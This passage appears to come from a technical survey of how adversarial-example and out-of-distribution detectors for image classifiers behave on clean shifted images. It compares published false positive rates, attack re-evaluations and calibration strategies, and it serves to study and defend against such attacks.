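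| Maximum noise | Threshold set for 1% FPR | Threshold set for 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.93% | 4.77% |
| 8/255 | 1.05% | 4.46% |
| 32/255 | 12.38% | 17.51% |

Noise of up to 8/255, a common attack budget, hardly changed the false positive rate. This is good evidence that the detector doesn't react only to the size of a change. At 32/255, the rate was about 12 times the intended level with the strict threshold and 3.5 times with the looser one.

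These alarms also probably weren't useful as warnings. Vacanti and Van Looveren's detector gave higher scores to corruptions that caused errors, but here the noise didn't change any predictions. Some predictions would have been wrong before the noise was added, but probably only a small share, since the classifier was usually right on clean images.

Yun and colleagues calibrated a threshold on one kind of harmless change and tested it on others. A threshold set for a 5% false positive rate on noisy copies flagged 54% of mirrored copies and 66% of cropped ones. A threshold set on cropped copies flagged 27% of mirrored copies and 22% of noisy ones. These rates shouldn't be expected in deployment, because the statistic compared each altered image with its original, which a working detector wouldn't have. But the results show that ordinary variation can cause many false alarms if the calibration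 images don't include it.

JPEG compression can have a similarly large effect. In *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, Kim, Kim and Woo (2026) found that the false positive rate of a response-instability detector was 6.7% at an estimated JPEG quality of 90 or more and 87.2% below 50.

### A broad claim based on one corruption

Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, use prime numbers to build a second version of each image. In their example, the method treats a colour value of 0.38 as follows:

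1. It multiplies the value by 100 to get 38.
2. It moves 38 to the nearest prime below or above, 37 or 41. A secret setting for that position in the image decides which.
3. It divides by 100 again, giving 0.37 or 0.41.

The detector then finds the image's nearest neighbours in two spaces, the classifier's features and the rounded images. In the feature space, a clean image of a dog should lie near other dog images, but an attack may move it near cat images. In the rounded space, even a clean image has neighbours with mixed labels, and a small perturbation should change that mixture less. The detector summarises the mismatch between the two spaces in six numbers, which a trained statistical classifier uses to label the image as clean or attacked. Accuracy was between 84% and 90% against attackers who knew the design but not the secret settings, compared with about 97% for most ordinary attacks.

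The paper concludes that the method "does not misclassify natural corruptions as adversarial". It names 15 corruptions, including snow, fog, pixelation and JPEG compression, but gives results for only one, Gaussian noise. Accuracy was 96.43%, precision 0.97 and recall 0.96. The paper gives no false positive rate, but one can estimate it. If half the test images were attacked and the other half were clean images with noise, then

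FPR = 0.96 × 0.03 / 0.97 ≈ 3%

That would be a good result, but the table doesn't show which images counted as positive. If the noisy ones did, a recall of 0.96 would mean that the detector flagged 96% of them. The accompanying text suggests that they didn't. Either way, the result doesn't cover the other 14 corruptions.

Kaul and colleagues also tested how well the detector transferred to two vision-language models, using photographs of food and other objects. AUROC was often 0.99, but accuracy was mostly between 83% and 91%. If scores followed the bell curves in the earlier sketch example, an AUROC of 0.99 would allow an accuracy of about 95% at the best threshold. The threshold may therefore have been wrong for these images, but the published figures don't show whether the extra errors were false alarms or missed attacks.

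### Counting blur as an attack

Kaul and colleagues include plain Gaussian blur and an 8-degree rotation among their attacks. Ordinary photographs that are out of focus or tilted are clean, so the detection rates for these two changes also suggest how the detector might treat such photographs.

They compared their detector with several others, including MagNet. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's features lie from those typical of each class, and feature squeezing compares the classifier's predictions before and after simplifying the image. The rates below for unaltered images are calculated from the published accuracies and detection rates, assuming equal numbers of clean and attacked images.

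| Detector | Unaltered images flagged | Blurred images flagged | Rotated images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaul and colleagues | 2–4% | 73.0% | 95.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 13% | 12.4% | 13.3% |
| Feature squeezing | 21% | 24.5% | 26.6% |
| MagNet | 26% | 23.1% | 24.4% |

In the paper, the first detector does clearly best on blur and rotation, but it would be the worst of the four on both for someone who wants to accept clean photographs. The other three flagged altered images about as often as unaltered ones, although their false positive rates were already high.

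There are two reasons for caution. The detector may have learned to flag blur and rotation because its training data labelled them as attacks. If so, different labels might reduce the problem. The researchers may also have kept only altered images that the classifier got wrong, like the two blurred examples they show. Averly and Chao's standard would justify alarms on those images, but the alarms still wouldn't be evidence of tampering.

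Yun and colleagues count an alarm on a blurred image as a false positive, whereas the other paper's test rewards such alarms. The two papers' headline results are therefore not directly comparable.

### The measurements side by side

The table lists these results and two from earlier work, but it isn't a complete list. The thresholds and the strength of the shifts differ, so the table can't be used to rank the detectors.

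| Detector | Clean shift tested | Unit judged | FPR | Not tested or not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *USAD*, PCD | CIFAR-10.1 | batch of 50 | 7.77% | combined statistic, stronger shifts, attacks on CIFAR-10.1 |
| *USAD*, VD | CIFAR-10.1 | batch of 50 | 9.75% | the same |
| Yun and colleagues | brightness, contrast, blur | image | 4.68–6.46% | detection of attacks on the shifted images |
| Yun and colleagues | noise, pixelation | image | 35.00%, 78.78% | the same |
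| Kaul and colleagues | Gaussian noise | image | not given, possibly about 3% | the other 14 corruptions |
| Kaul and colleagues | blur, counted as an attack | image | 73.0% | whether the classifier was still right |
| Kim and colleagues | JPEG compression, by estimated quality | image | 6.7–87.2% | drawings and other changes of style |
| GeoDetect's LID measure, adapted by Wan and Yang | satellite images, food, textures | image | 56.95%, 2.0%, 0.9% | GeoDetect's three other measures |
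| Qin and colleagues' capsule network | Corrupted MNIST | image | at least 26% on average | rate for correctly read digits |

Most of these tests use altered photographs or digits. The satellite images are the only clear change of domain, and they produced one of the higher rates. The table has no results for sketches, paintings or medical scans.

### When a paper reports no such test

If a paper doesn't report a detector's false positive rate on clean shifted images, the rate is unknown. Neither the omission nor a low rate on familiar images is evidence of how the detector performs on shifted ones. For example, MirrorCheck's false positive rates of 8.5% to 16.0% are for familiar photographs, and its rate on sketches could be higher or lower.

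A detector's design can suggest what to test first. One that redraws images from class labels needs testing on unknown objects, and one that measures fine texture needs testing on compressed files. But the design doesn't show how often the detector will reject clean images. It would be hard to predict from the design alone that Yun and colleagues' detector would accept blurred images and reject pixelated ones.

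Sometimes other published figures at least limit the possible rate. If a test set contains equal numbers of attacked images and clean shifted ones, and the detector's accuracy is A, then

FPR ≤ 2 × (1 − A)

An accuracy of 90% therefore allows an FPR of up to 20%. Clean accuracy after rejections also limits the FPR, but AUROC does not. If the classifier labels 55% of clean sketches correctly and the detector lets those through, the detector can have flagged at most 45% of the clean sketches.

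Anyone with a working copy of the detector can measure the rate directly, using the original threshold and clean images from the new domain, without any attacks. Kaul and colleagues report a running time of 0.12 seconds per image, so their detector could score 5,000 clean sketches in ten minutes.

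## Testing attacked images in every domain

Testing a detector on sketches requires attacking sketches and counting how many of the attacks it catches, because its detection rate may be different from the rate on photographs. Clean sketches alone aren't enough, since a detector that never raises an alarm has a false positive rate of 0% on them.

One reason is that an unfamiliar domain can lower the scores, as the house numbers did. The domain can also change how easily an attack succeeds. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) attacked a robustly trained CIFAR-10 classifier. They tried to make it assign each image to a randomly chosen class, using a perturbation budget of 8/255.

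| Starting images | Attacks that reached the chosen class |
|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 5.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 22.9% |
| ImageNet photographs | 44.9% |
| Photographs from the internet | 46.3% |
| PASCAL VOC photographs | 54.9% |
| Random noise | 87.9% |

Robust training protected the classifier much less on most unfamiliar images than on CIFAR-10, but more on digits. This pattern would have been hard to guess from the CIFAR-10 result. Detectors were also vulnerable on unfamiliar images. Attackers could evade feature squeezing with a smaller perturbation when they started from an unfamiliar image, and attacks on unfamiliar images got past MagNet with a success rate of up to 97.3%.

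### What a sound test includes

When a defence includes a detector, an evaluation should count an attack as successful only if the classifier is wrong and the detector doesn't flag the image. Suppose one attack targets only the classifier and fools it on 95% of sketches. The detector flags 90% of those, so 9.5% of all sketches get through. A second attack targets both the classifier and the detector. It fools the classifier on only 60% of sketches, but the detector flags just 20% of those, so 48% get through. The second attack looks weaker if we count only the classifier's errors, but it succeeds about five times as often.

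*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) measured how much the target of the attack matters. One OOD detector, OSAD, had an AUROC of 0.813 when the attack targeted the classifier and 0.544 when it targeted the detector. OSAD's developers had tested it only against attacks on the classifier.

Testing at one attack budget isn't enough either. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced ALOE, a robust detector with an AUROC of 0.913 on CIFAR-10 under attacks of 1/255. When Azizmalayeri's team retrained it for attacks of 8/255 and tested it at that budget on a different mix of images, its AUROC was 0.287. The kind of budget also matters. *TARO* (2026) reports an attack that makes smooth, broad changes, limited by how different the image looks rather than by a maximum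 change per pixel. This attack reduced accuracy with two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0%.

Defences that make random choices need repeated trials, because the same image can be classified correctly in one trial and wrongly in the next. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) attacked the same 60 images three times. Accuracy in the three trials was 48%, 57% and 58% when they purified each attacked image once, and between 55% and 58% when they averaged the predictions from 50 purifications.

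Averaging suits a system that receives each image only once. If a random detector catches an attacked image 80% of the time and the attacker can upload it ten times, at least one copy has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, chance of getting through. The evaluation should therefore state how many attempts it allows.

Evaluators also have to choose target classes the same way in every domain. Against the robustly trained classifier, 44.9% of attacks on ImageNet photographs succeeded when the target was a random class, but only 4.9% did when it was the class to which the classifier gave the lowest probability. If an evaluator used random targets for photographs and least likely ones for unknown objects, the classifier would seem much more robust on unknown objects than it is.

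Strong attacks on generative defences take a lot of computing time. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports a rate of 16 images a day for a diffusion purifier on one A100, a powerful graphics processor. At that rate, the 7,000 attacked images in the photo site's test plan would take about 438 processor-days. The site could run the strongest attack on 100 images per domain and weaker ones on the rest, but its margin of error for the strongest attack would then be up to ten percentage points. If evaluators save the attacked images, they can score them again without repeating the attack.

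MirrorCheck and *USAD* have both faced attackers who knew about the detector, but only on familiar images.

### Unusual images made to look familiar

Sehwag and colleagues also tried to hide unusual images from OOD detectors, including ODIN, which flags an image if the classifier's confidence, after some adjustment, is low. With a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, ODIN caught more than 78% of the unaltered images from each unfamiliar dataset. They then perturbed ImageNet photographs so that the classifier confidently assigned them to one of its ten classes. ODIN missed 68.8% of these at a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 97.4% at 16/255.

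As an attack detector, ODIN would therefore have done worse than chance on these photographs, flagging at least 78% of the clean ones and only 2.6% of the attacked ones. The perturbation removed the low confidence that made the clean photographs look suspicious. A second detector missed only 47.5% of the attacked photographs, though the researchers suspected that this was merely because it gave their attack poor guidance.

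In the 2022 re-test, Azizmalayeri's team directly attacked a wide range of OOD detectors, including several designed to withstand attacks. The table shows AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar ones, with an attack budget of 8/255.

| Detector | No attack | Familiar images attacked | Unfamiliar images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer with Mahalanobis distance | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
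| ALOE | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| Best earlier method when both are attacked | 0.821 | 0.613 | 0.648 | 0.415 |
| The team's own detector, ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

When both groups were attacked, every earlier method did worse than chance. This is a very harsh test because the attacker can move the two groups towards each other, and in practice most images are clean. In the middle columns, which are more realistic, some of the robust detectors still beat chance slightly.

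Standard attacks on the classifier can also fool OOD detectors. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 detectors that developers can add to a trained classifier. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 classifier and PGD attacks of 4/255, nine of the 16 had an AUROC below 1%. These nine nearly always scored attacked images as more normal than clean ones, probably because PGD makes the classifier very confident in its wrong answer.

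Reversing the scores would turn these nine into excellent detectors of this attack, but not of others. For example, the largest raw class score had an AUROC of 0.12% for PGD and 63% for DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label. Reversing the score would change these to 99.88% and 37%. The detector that did best against PGD, based on Mahalanobis distance, would also look almost perfect in a paper that tested only PGD. Its AUROC was 99.95% for that attack, but 53% for a one-step attack and 49% for DeepFool.

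Lorenz and colleagues recommend that developers start with strong standard attacks, move on to larger datasets and several models, plan for countermeasures, and finally test adaptive attacks. They don't consider the last stage the ultimate goal for OOD detectors, but it seems necessary for a detector meant to catch attackers.

### How re-evaluation lowered the figures for diffusion purification

An effective attack requires calculating how each pixel affects the final answer. With a diffusion purifier, this calculation runs back through every denoising step and needs a lot of memory, so early evaluations approximated it. Poor approximations weaken the attack and make the defence look stronger than it is.

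In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) used a better approximation. Du and colleagues later did the full calculation by recomputing the steps instead of storing them all. The figures below show accuracy under attack, with budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Purifier and dataset | Earlier method | Stronger attack | Re-evaluated by |
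|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 74.38% | 46.84% | Lee and Kim |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 70.64% | 42.75% | Du and colleagues |
| GDMP, CIFAR-10 | 75.59% | 24.06% | Lee and Kim |
| ADP, CIFAR-10 | 66.91% | 33.48% | Lee and Kim |
| DiffPure, ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 40.93% | 22% | Du and colleagues |
| DiffPure, ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 44.39% | 34% | Du and colleagues |

The new ImageNet figures come from only 100 images, so they are uncertain by eight or nine percentage points. Given the CIFAR-10 results, the early figures were almost certainly too high. DiffPure still helps, since an undefended classifier gets almost no images right under such attacks, but the best robustly trained CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison reached 75.28% at the same budget.

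*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) concludes that the remaining robustness comes mainly from the purifiers' randomness, which makes attacks fail, and that the purifiers do little to remove the perturbation. Much of the protection disappeared when the attacker knew the purifier's random choices. *FlowPure* (2025) introduces a different kind of purifier and reports that none of the purifiers tested, including its own, were viable in practice against attackers with full knowledge of the system.

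Simpler defences do no better in new settings. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests defences on pages from online shops, the kind of input an AI shopping agent receives. Against an attacker who didn't know the defence, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise. When the attacker knew the defence, accuracy fell to 8.3% and 12.1%, respectively.

Du and colleagues also protected a CIFAR-10 classifier with purifiers trained on other datasets, first photographs of food and then CINIC-10, a mixture of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures. The results show why weak attacks are a particular problem for comparisons between domains.

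| Purifier trained on | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, weaker attack | Accuracy, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food photographs | 82.75% | 36.86% | 7.65% |
| CINIC-10 | 90.43% | 43.33% | 37.89% |

A weak attack can hide a failure that occurs only in unfamiliar domains. Under the weaker attack, the food purifier was only 6.5 points behind, which could suggest that the training images hardly mattered. Under the stronger attack, it was 30 points behind and gave almost no protection.

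### Turning a robust detector into a robust classifier

Most evaluators can't re-attack every published detector, but a theorem helps them judge which results are believable. Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a robust detector can be used to build a robust classifier.

The theorem treats the classifier and its detector as one system that either gives a label or rejects the image. The system is robust on a clean image x, up to a distance ε, if it labels x correctly and then labels correctly or rejects every image within ε of x. If it is robust on, say, 70% of images at distance ε, the new classifier labels at least 70% correctly under any attack of up to ε/2. It handles an incoming image x̂ like this:

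1. Run the system on x̂. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and use that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose ε is 8/255 and an attacker has moved x̂ by at most 4/255 from a clean photograph of a dog on which the system is robust. If the system labels x̂, the label must be "dog", because x̂ is within 8/255 of the photograph. If the system rejects x̂, the search will find an accepted image, since the original photograph is within 4/255 of x̂. The search might find a different image first, but that image is at most 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 from the original, so its label must also be "dog". The radius halves because the attacker's change and the search's change must together stay within ε.

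The search makes this classifier too slow to use. Within a limit of 4/255, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image can usually be set to nine levels, which gives about 10²⁹³¹ images to check. The classifier's existence in theory therefore doesn't prove that a practical robust classifier is possible.

The theorem is still useful because the slow classifier needs no more training data than the detector did. Tramèr argues that robust classifiers seem to be limited by a shortage of data, not of computing power. Robust training can already reach 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training images, but classifying new attacked images remains difficult. A detector that implies a far more robust classifier than anyone has built therefore deserves the same doubt as a direct claim to have built one. This argument about data is plausible but unproven, so the theorem can give reason to doubt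 a result but cannot refute it.

Results for defences with mathematical guarantees closely match the theorem. In 2021, the best guaranteed accuracy for a CIFAR-10 classifier was 39% at 4/255, and a detector had a guaranteed accuracy of 37% at 8/255.

Tramèr then examined 14 published detectors, most of which had faced only fixed attacks that ignored the detector. Papers often report error rates but not the robustness of the whole system, which is at least

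1 − (FPR + FNR + clean error)

Here FNR is the share of attacks that the detector misses, and clean error is the share of clean images that the classifier gets wrong. For 12 of the 14 detectors, the result implied a classifier much more robust than the best then known. Tramèr's example is a CIFAR-10 detector that Miller and colleagues published in 2019. Its result implied a classifier with 75% accuracy against perturbations with an L2 length of 1.45, where the best robust classifier had 30% accuracy. Other researchers had already broken several of the 14 detectors with stronger attacks.

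### Checking each domain for plausibility

The same formula works for any domain whose images have correct labels. If the photo site's invented results came from attacks of 8/255, they imply the following accuracies for a classifier under attacks of 4/255.

| Domain and threshold | FPR | Missed attacks | Clean error | Implied accuracy, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, frozen threshold | 5% | 9% | 20% | 66% |
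| Sketches, frozen threshold | 44% | 0.2% | 40% | 16% |
| Sketches, own threshold | 1% | 25% | 40% | 34% |

The 30 robust ImageNet models in Bunzel's comparison averaged about 47% at 4/255. Comparing against the best of them would be fairer, but 66% is high enough to justify testing with stronger attacks before trusting the result.

The 34% for sketches may be less believable than the 66%, even though it is lower. Robust ImageNet models lost 27 points on shifted images in OODRobustBench, and subtracting those from 47% gives a very rough baseline of 20% for sketches. The 34% is 1.7 times its baseline, while the 66% is about 1.4 times the 47%. To get a proper baseline, the site could attack a robustly trained classifier on the same sketches at 4/255.

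The sketch results pass the check at the frozen threshold, but only because the detector rejects so many clean sketches that the formula implies very little. Passing the check is therefore not evidence that a detector is robust.

The budget also has to suit the domain. One of the 14 detectors had good reported results on MNIST with perturbations of up to 8.9 in L2 length. That is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could replace a 3 with an 8.

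The check can't be applied to papers that report only AUROC. It also doesn't cover attacks that paste a patch onto the image, because the size of a patch doesn't behave like a distance, or photographs of unknown objects, because no label for them is correct.

### Attacks that cause alarms

An attacker may also want the detector to flag an in-distribution image. Chen and colleagues describe a car with an OOD detector that screens images before they reach its sign classifier. An attacker slightly perturbs the image of a stop sign, the detector rejects it as unfamiliar, and the car doesn't stop.

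In their tests, very small perturbations, of at most 1/255, were enough to make familiar images look unfamiliar and unfamiliar ones look familiar. When set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the best standard detector also accepted 4.17% of unfamiliar images before the attack and 99.02% after it. In one of their tests, Azizmalayeri's team perturbed only the familiar images, at 8/255, and the Vision Transformer's AUROC fell from 0.995 to 0.136. This means it usually rated the perturbed familiar images as less familiar than images that really were unfamiliar.

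An attacker could use false alarms to overwhelm the people who check them. Sehwag and colleagues attacked Clarifai's commercial content moderation model, which sorts images into "safe" and four kinds of objectionable content. They got the model to place 30 harmless images of digits, clothes and random noise in all four objectionable categories, using about 3,000 queries on average. An attacker with many fake accounts could upload thousands of such images.

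These experiments targeted OOD detectors and a moderation model, so they don't show how easily an attacker could set off a consistency detector. An attack detector that flags a perturbed image is technically right, even if the classifier still labels the image correctly. But reviewers lose as much time as they would to a false alarm, and if the attacker has tampered with somebody else's picture, an innocent person may lose an account.

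A high false positive rate makes this attack easier. If a perturbation raised every score in the photo site's example by 1, the frozen threshold would flag 26% of photographs instead of 5%, and 80% of sketches instead of 44%. An attacker may not need a perturbation. Sehwag and colleagues mention reports that the London police's software for finding nudity in photographs kept flagging pictures of deserts. Anyone who knew that could have flooded the software with false positives by submitting unaltered desert photographs.

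## Lowering false positives without letting attacks through

Raising the threshold for every image would make the detector accept more desert images and sketches, but it would also let more attacks through. More selective fixes accept only some of the images the detector would otherwise have flagged, but attackers can then try to imitate those images.

### A separate threshold for each domain

An operator with clean examples from a new domain can use them to set a separate threshold for that domain. This brought the false positive rate of Yun and colleagues' detector back to about 5% on noisy and pixelated images, but they didn't report how many attacks on those images it caught with the new thresholds.

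Wan and Yang measured both false positives and missed attacks. They set thresholds for a false positive rate of 0.5%, first on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and then on 3,000 images from the new domain. These are their results for satellite images.

| Detector | FPR, photograph threshold | TPR, photograph threshold | FPR, satellite threshold | TPR, satellite threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoDetect's LID measure, adapted | 56.95% | 84.16% | 0.20% | 28.71% |
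| ResidualDiag | 34.90% | 93.07% | 0.30% | 31.68% |
| ResidualMSE | 33.00% | 91.09% | 0.25% | 26.73% |
| CSR | 0.05% | 89.11% | 0.20% | 97.03% |
| VoteAlign | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

With the satellite thresholds, LID and the two residual detectors raised almost no false alarms but missed about 70% of attacks. Their scores for clean and attacked satellite images overlap, so they had previously caught most attacks only by flagging a large share of all satellite images.

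CSR measures how an image's features change after frequency filtering. Its satellite threshold was less strict and caught more attacks. VoteAlign didn't need a new threshold. The detection rates are rough because they come from only about 100 successful attacks, none of which targeted the detectors.

### When an attacker can influence the domain label

Using a separate threshold for each domain relies on images having the correct domain label. In the earlier bell-curve example, raising the threshold for sketches by 1.5 brought their false positive rate back to 5%, but it also cut the detection rate for attacked photographs mislabelled as sketches from 91% to about 44%. An attacker could exploit this by getting an attacked photograph labelled as a sketch.

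Suppose the photo site receives 100,000 clean images, 5% of them sketches, and 100 attacked photographs.

| | One frozen threshold | Separate thresholds, correct labels | Separate thresholds, all attacks disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | about 6,960 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Attacks caught | 91 | 91 | 44 |
| Alarms that are real | 1.3% | 1.8% | 0.9% |

With correct labels, separate thresholds prevent about 1,960 false alarms without missing any more attacks. If every attacker uses the disguise, the site misses 47 more attacks, and a smaller share of its alarms are real than before the change. If only one attacker in ten manages to use it, the detection rate falls to about 87%.

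The disguise works only if it changes the domain label without raising the detection score. An attacker who redrew the photograph in pencil would gain nothing, because the pencil lines would add 1.5 to the score. But if uploaders choose the label from a menu, an attacker can select "sketch". If a neural network assigns the label, an attacker can try to fool that network with the same perturbation that fools the classifier. A label is harder to fake if it comes from something the attacker doesn't control, such as a hospital's direct connection to its own scanner.

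Mislabelling the domain of clean images can also raise the false positive rate. If the system mislabels 10% of clean sketches as photographs, the false positive rate for sketches rises from 5% to about 9%.

### A wider set of clean images

A detector can instead learn from a wider range of clean images, as SCENE-BERT proposed for unusual scenes. This avoids the need for a domain label, but the effect depends on where the new images are added. Adding sketches only to the calibration set moves the single threshold for all images, and in the earlier example a half-and-half mixture caused the detector to miss 42% of attacked photographs. Adding them to the data that shape the score, such as an autoencoder's training images or a set of reference embeddings, could lower the scores of clean sketches without moving the threshold.

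The choice of training images also matters. At the start of each round of training, Wan and Yang find the 1% of clean images that score highest and train two of VoteAlign's three scoring networks to rank attacks above them. Karunanayake and colleagues describe a similar technique in ATOM, an OOD detector. Its developers found that most additional examples did little to improve the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar images, so they selected difficult examples near that boundary. For an attack detector, a few hundred clean scans that currently cause false alarms may be more useful than thousands of drawings it already recognises as clean.

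No collection can include every kind of image, and according to the survey, an auxiliary dataset is unlikely to cover everything unfamiliar. A wider collection may also help attackers. If a detector measures a photograph's distance to the nearest clean reference, adding varied references makes an attacked photograph more likely to fall near one. References taken from past uploads may also include undetected attacks.

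### An allowance for natural shift

Batch detectors such as *USAD* normally ask whether two sets of images come from exactly the same source. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*, test whether the distance between the sources, d(P, Q), exceeds an accepted amount, ε:

H₀: d(P, Q) ≤ ε, against H₁: d(P, Q) > ε

An operator could set ε by measuring the distance between two clean collections that both count as normal, such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1. Zhou and colleagues' distance uses a similarity that equals 1 for identical images. Let a be the average similarity within the reference source, b the average within the new source, and c the average between them. Then

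d = (a + b − 2c) / (4 − a − b)

If a and b are 0.50 and c is 0.45, the distance is 0.10/3, or 0.033. If a and b are 0.10 and c is 0.05, the numerator is the same but the distance is 0.10/3.8, or 0.026. The denominator gives more weight to a difference between tightly clustered sources, which the researchers found easier to tell apart using limited samples.

*USAD* sets its threshold by shuffling the two sets together, but this doesn't work when the sources may differ, because their images are no longer interchangeable. Zhou and colleagues instead use the approximate distribution of the measured distance when the true distance is exactly ε. For a 5% error rate, the threshold is

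ε + 1.645 · σ / √m

Here m is the number of images in each set and σ measures how much the estimate varies. If ε is 0.033 and σ is 0.2, the threshold is 0.066 for 100 images and 0.043 for 1,000. As the sets grow, the threshold approaches ε instead of zero, so a tiny natural difference alone doesn't raise an alarm in a large batch.

An attack can also stay within the allowance. *USAD*'s reset thresholds still caught almost every fully attacked batch, but a few attacked images among many clean ones shift a batch much less. An allowance wide enough for sketches could exceed the shift that any small perturbation causes. The mathematics also requires the images to be independent draws from each source, and a series of uploads from one person isn't independent.

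A batch alarm also doesn't identify which images were attacked. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) noted this limitation, and also that such a test becomes less reliable as the sample shrinks.

### Checks in stages

Adding a second check can lower or raise the false positive rate, depending on how the system combines the results. Suppose each of two checks flags 20% of clean sketches, independently of the other. The false positive rate is 4% if an alarm requires both checks to flag the image, and 36% if either check is enough.

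VoteAlign flags an image only if the average score of three small networks is too high and a separate linear classifier confirms the alarm. In ten training runs on ImageNet photographs, the confirmation step removed 61.9% of the false alarms, while the average number of missed attacks rose only from 1.6 to 1.8 out of 3,066. The benefit could be smaller in a domain where clean images often trigger both checks.

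*VALD* uses stages to save time as well as to reduce false alarms. It protects models that describe images, and it applies the cheapest check first:

1. It makes ten altered copies of the image by cropping, blurring, compressing or masking some pixels. The vision encoder turns the original and the copies into embeddings. If the copies are similar enough to the original on average, VALD accepts the image and the model describes it as usual.
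2. Otherwise, the model describes the original and all ten copies. A text encoder compares the 11 descriptions, and VALD accepts the image if they agree closely enough.
3. If they don't, a larger language model combines the descriptions into one, keeping the details that most of them share. It never sees the image.

VALD's developers set the first threshold so that 95% of clean calibration images pass. The second stage clears roughly another 0.5% to 1%. The developers tested VALD with three attacks, using a large perturbation budget of 16/255 on COCO photographs.

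| Model that describes the image | Clean images passed | Attacked images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 96.0% | 99.1–99.8% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 95.4% | 99.7–99.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 93.0% | 91.2–98.7% |

When 5% of the images were attacked, about 57% of LLaVA's alarms were real. If one image in 1,000 were attacked, about 2.4% of the alarms would be real, assuming a false positive rate of 4%.

The clean test images were 1,000 photographs from COCO and 100 from Flickr8k, so the tests didn't include drawings, medical scans or other unusual domains. With the COCO thresholds, VALD still caught nearly all attacks on Flickr8k but flagged more clean images than on COCO, even though both collections contain everyday photographs. The developers conclude that the thresholds need recalibrating for different kinds of data.

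They consider a false alarm mostly a waste of computing time, since the image still gets a description. An image that passes the first check takes 1.9 seconds, compared with 22.9 seconds for one that goes through every stage. If 40% of clean sketches failed the first two checks, the average time per sketch would be about 10 seconds. On clean COCO photographs, sending every image through the last stage slightly improved the descriptions.

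On unfamiliar images, however, the descriptions may share a mistake. In one of the developers' examples, most copies of a picture of two motorcycles produced descriptions of three, and so did the final version. If a model consistently described an ultrasound scan as clouds, the second stage would accept the image because the descriptions agreed. This would avoid a false alarm but give the user a wrong description.

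VALD's order of checks also makes attacks easier, because an image that passes the first stage skips the others. One of the three attacks was designed to survive cropping, and a version of VALD that used only cropping gave almost no protection against it. The mixture of alterations worked much better, but the developers didn't test an attack designed to survive all of them.

### Layers that can each raise an alarm

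*MixDefense* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) combines two detectors, either of which can reject an image. An attacker therefore has to get past both, but clean images also have to pass both, which can raise the false positive rate.

The first layer looks for large perturbations by measuring colour noise. For each pixel, it averages the red, green and blue values, subtracts that average from each value, and combines the differences into one number. It then filters the resulting map and measures how widely the numbers spread. Most are close to zero in clean images, but large perturbations spread them out, and coloured film grain might too.

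A greyscale image has three identical colour values per pixel, so the map is zero everywhere. Clean pencil drawings and X-rays should therefore pass this layer, but attacked ones would also pass if the attacker changed all three values equally.

The second layer, an early version of ContraNet, looks for smaller perturbations by redrawing the image from its predicted label. MixDefense lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 94.3% to 90.3%. The tests covered CIFAR-10, handwritten digits and traffic signs, but no unusual domain.

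The layer that flags an image gives a clue about the size of the perturbation, but not about whether anyone attacked the image. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that MixDefense labels naturally corrupted images as attacks when the classifier gets them wrong. They call this a good side effect because rejecting a wrong answer doesn't reduce accuracy.

### One score for errors, unfamiliar images and attacks

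Lust and Condurache (2023), in *GIT*, set out to predict whether the classifier's label is wrong, whatever the reason. GIT first records the label, y, and then makes altered copies of the image with three smoothing filters and an autoencoder. For the original and each copy, T(x), it calculates

g_l = ‖∂L(F(T(x)), y) / ∂ω_l‖₁

F is the classifier, ω_l is the set of weights in layer l, and L measures how far the classifier's output for the copy is from the original label. A large value means the network's weights conflict strongly with that label. Simple statistical models combine the values from all layers and copies into one probability that the label is wrong.

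The table shows AUROC for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Lust and Condurache trained GIT either on a one-step attack alone or on examples of every problem they tested.

| Problem to detect | Trained on one attack | Trained on all problems |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on unaltered images | 87.2% | 87.3% |
| Mistakes caused by random noise | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| DeepFool attacks | 91.8% | 91.6% |
| House numbers | 73.9% | 81.3% |
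| Photographs of scenes from LSUN | 85.4% | 91.1% |

Wider training data helped most with unfamiliar content and hardly affected attack detection. For noise and attacks, GIT's scoring also accepts altered images that the classifier still labels correctly, as Averly and Chao's standard does.

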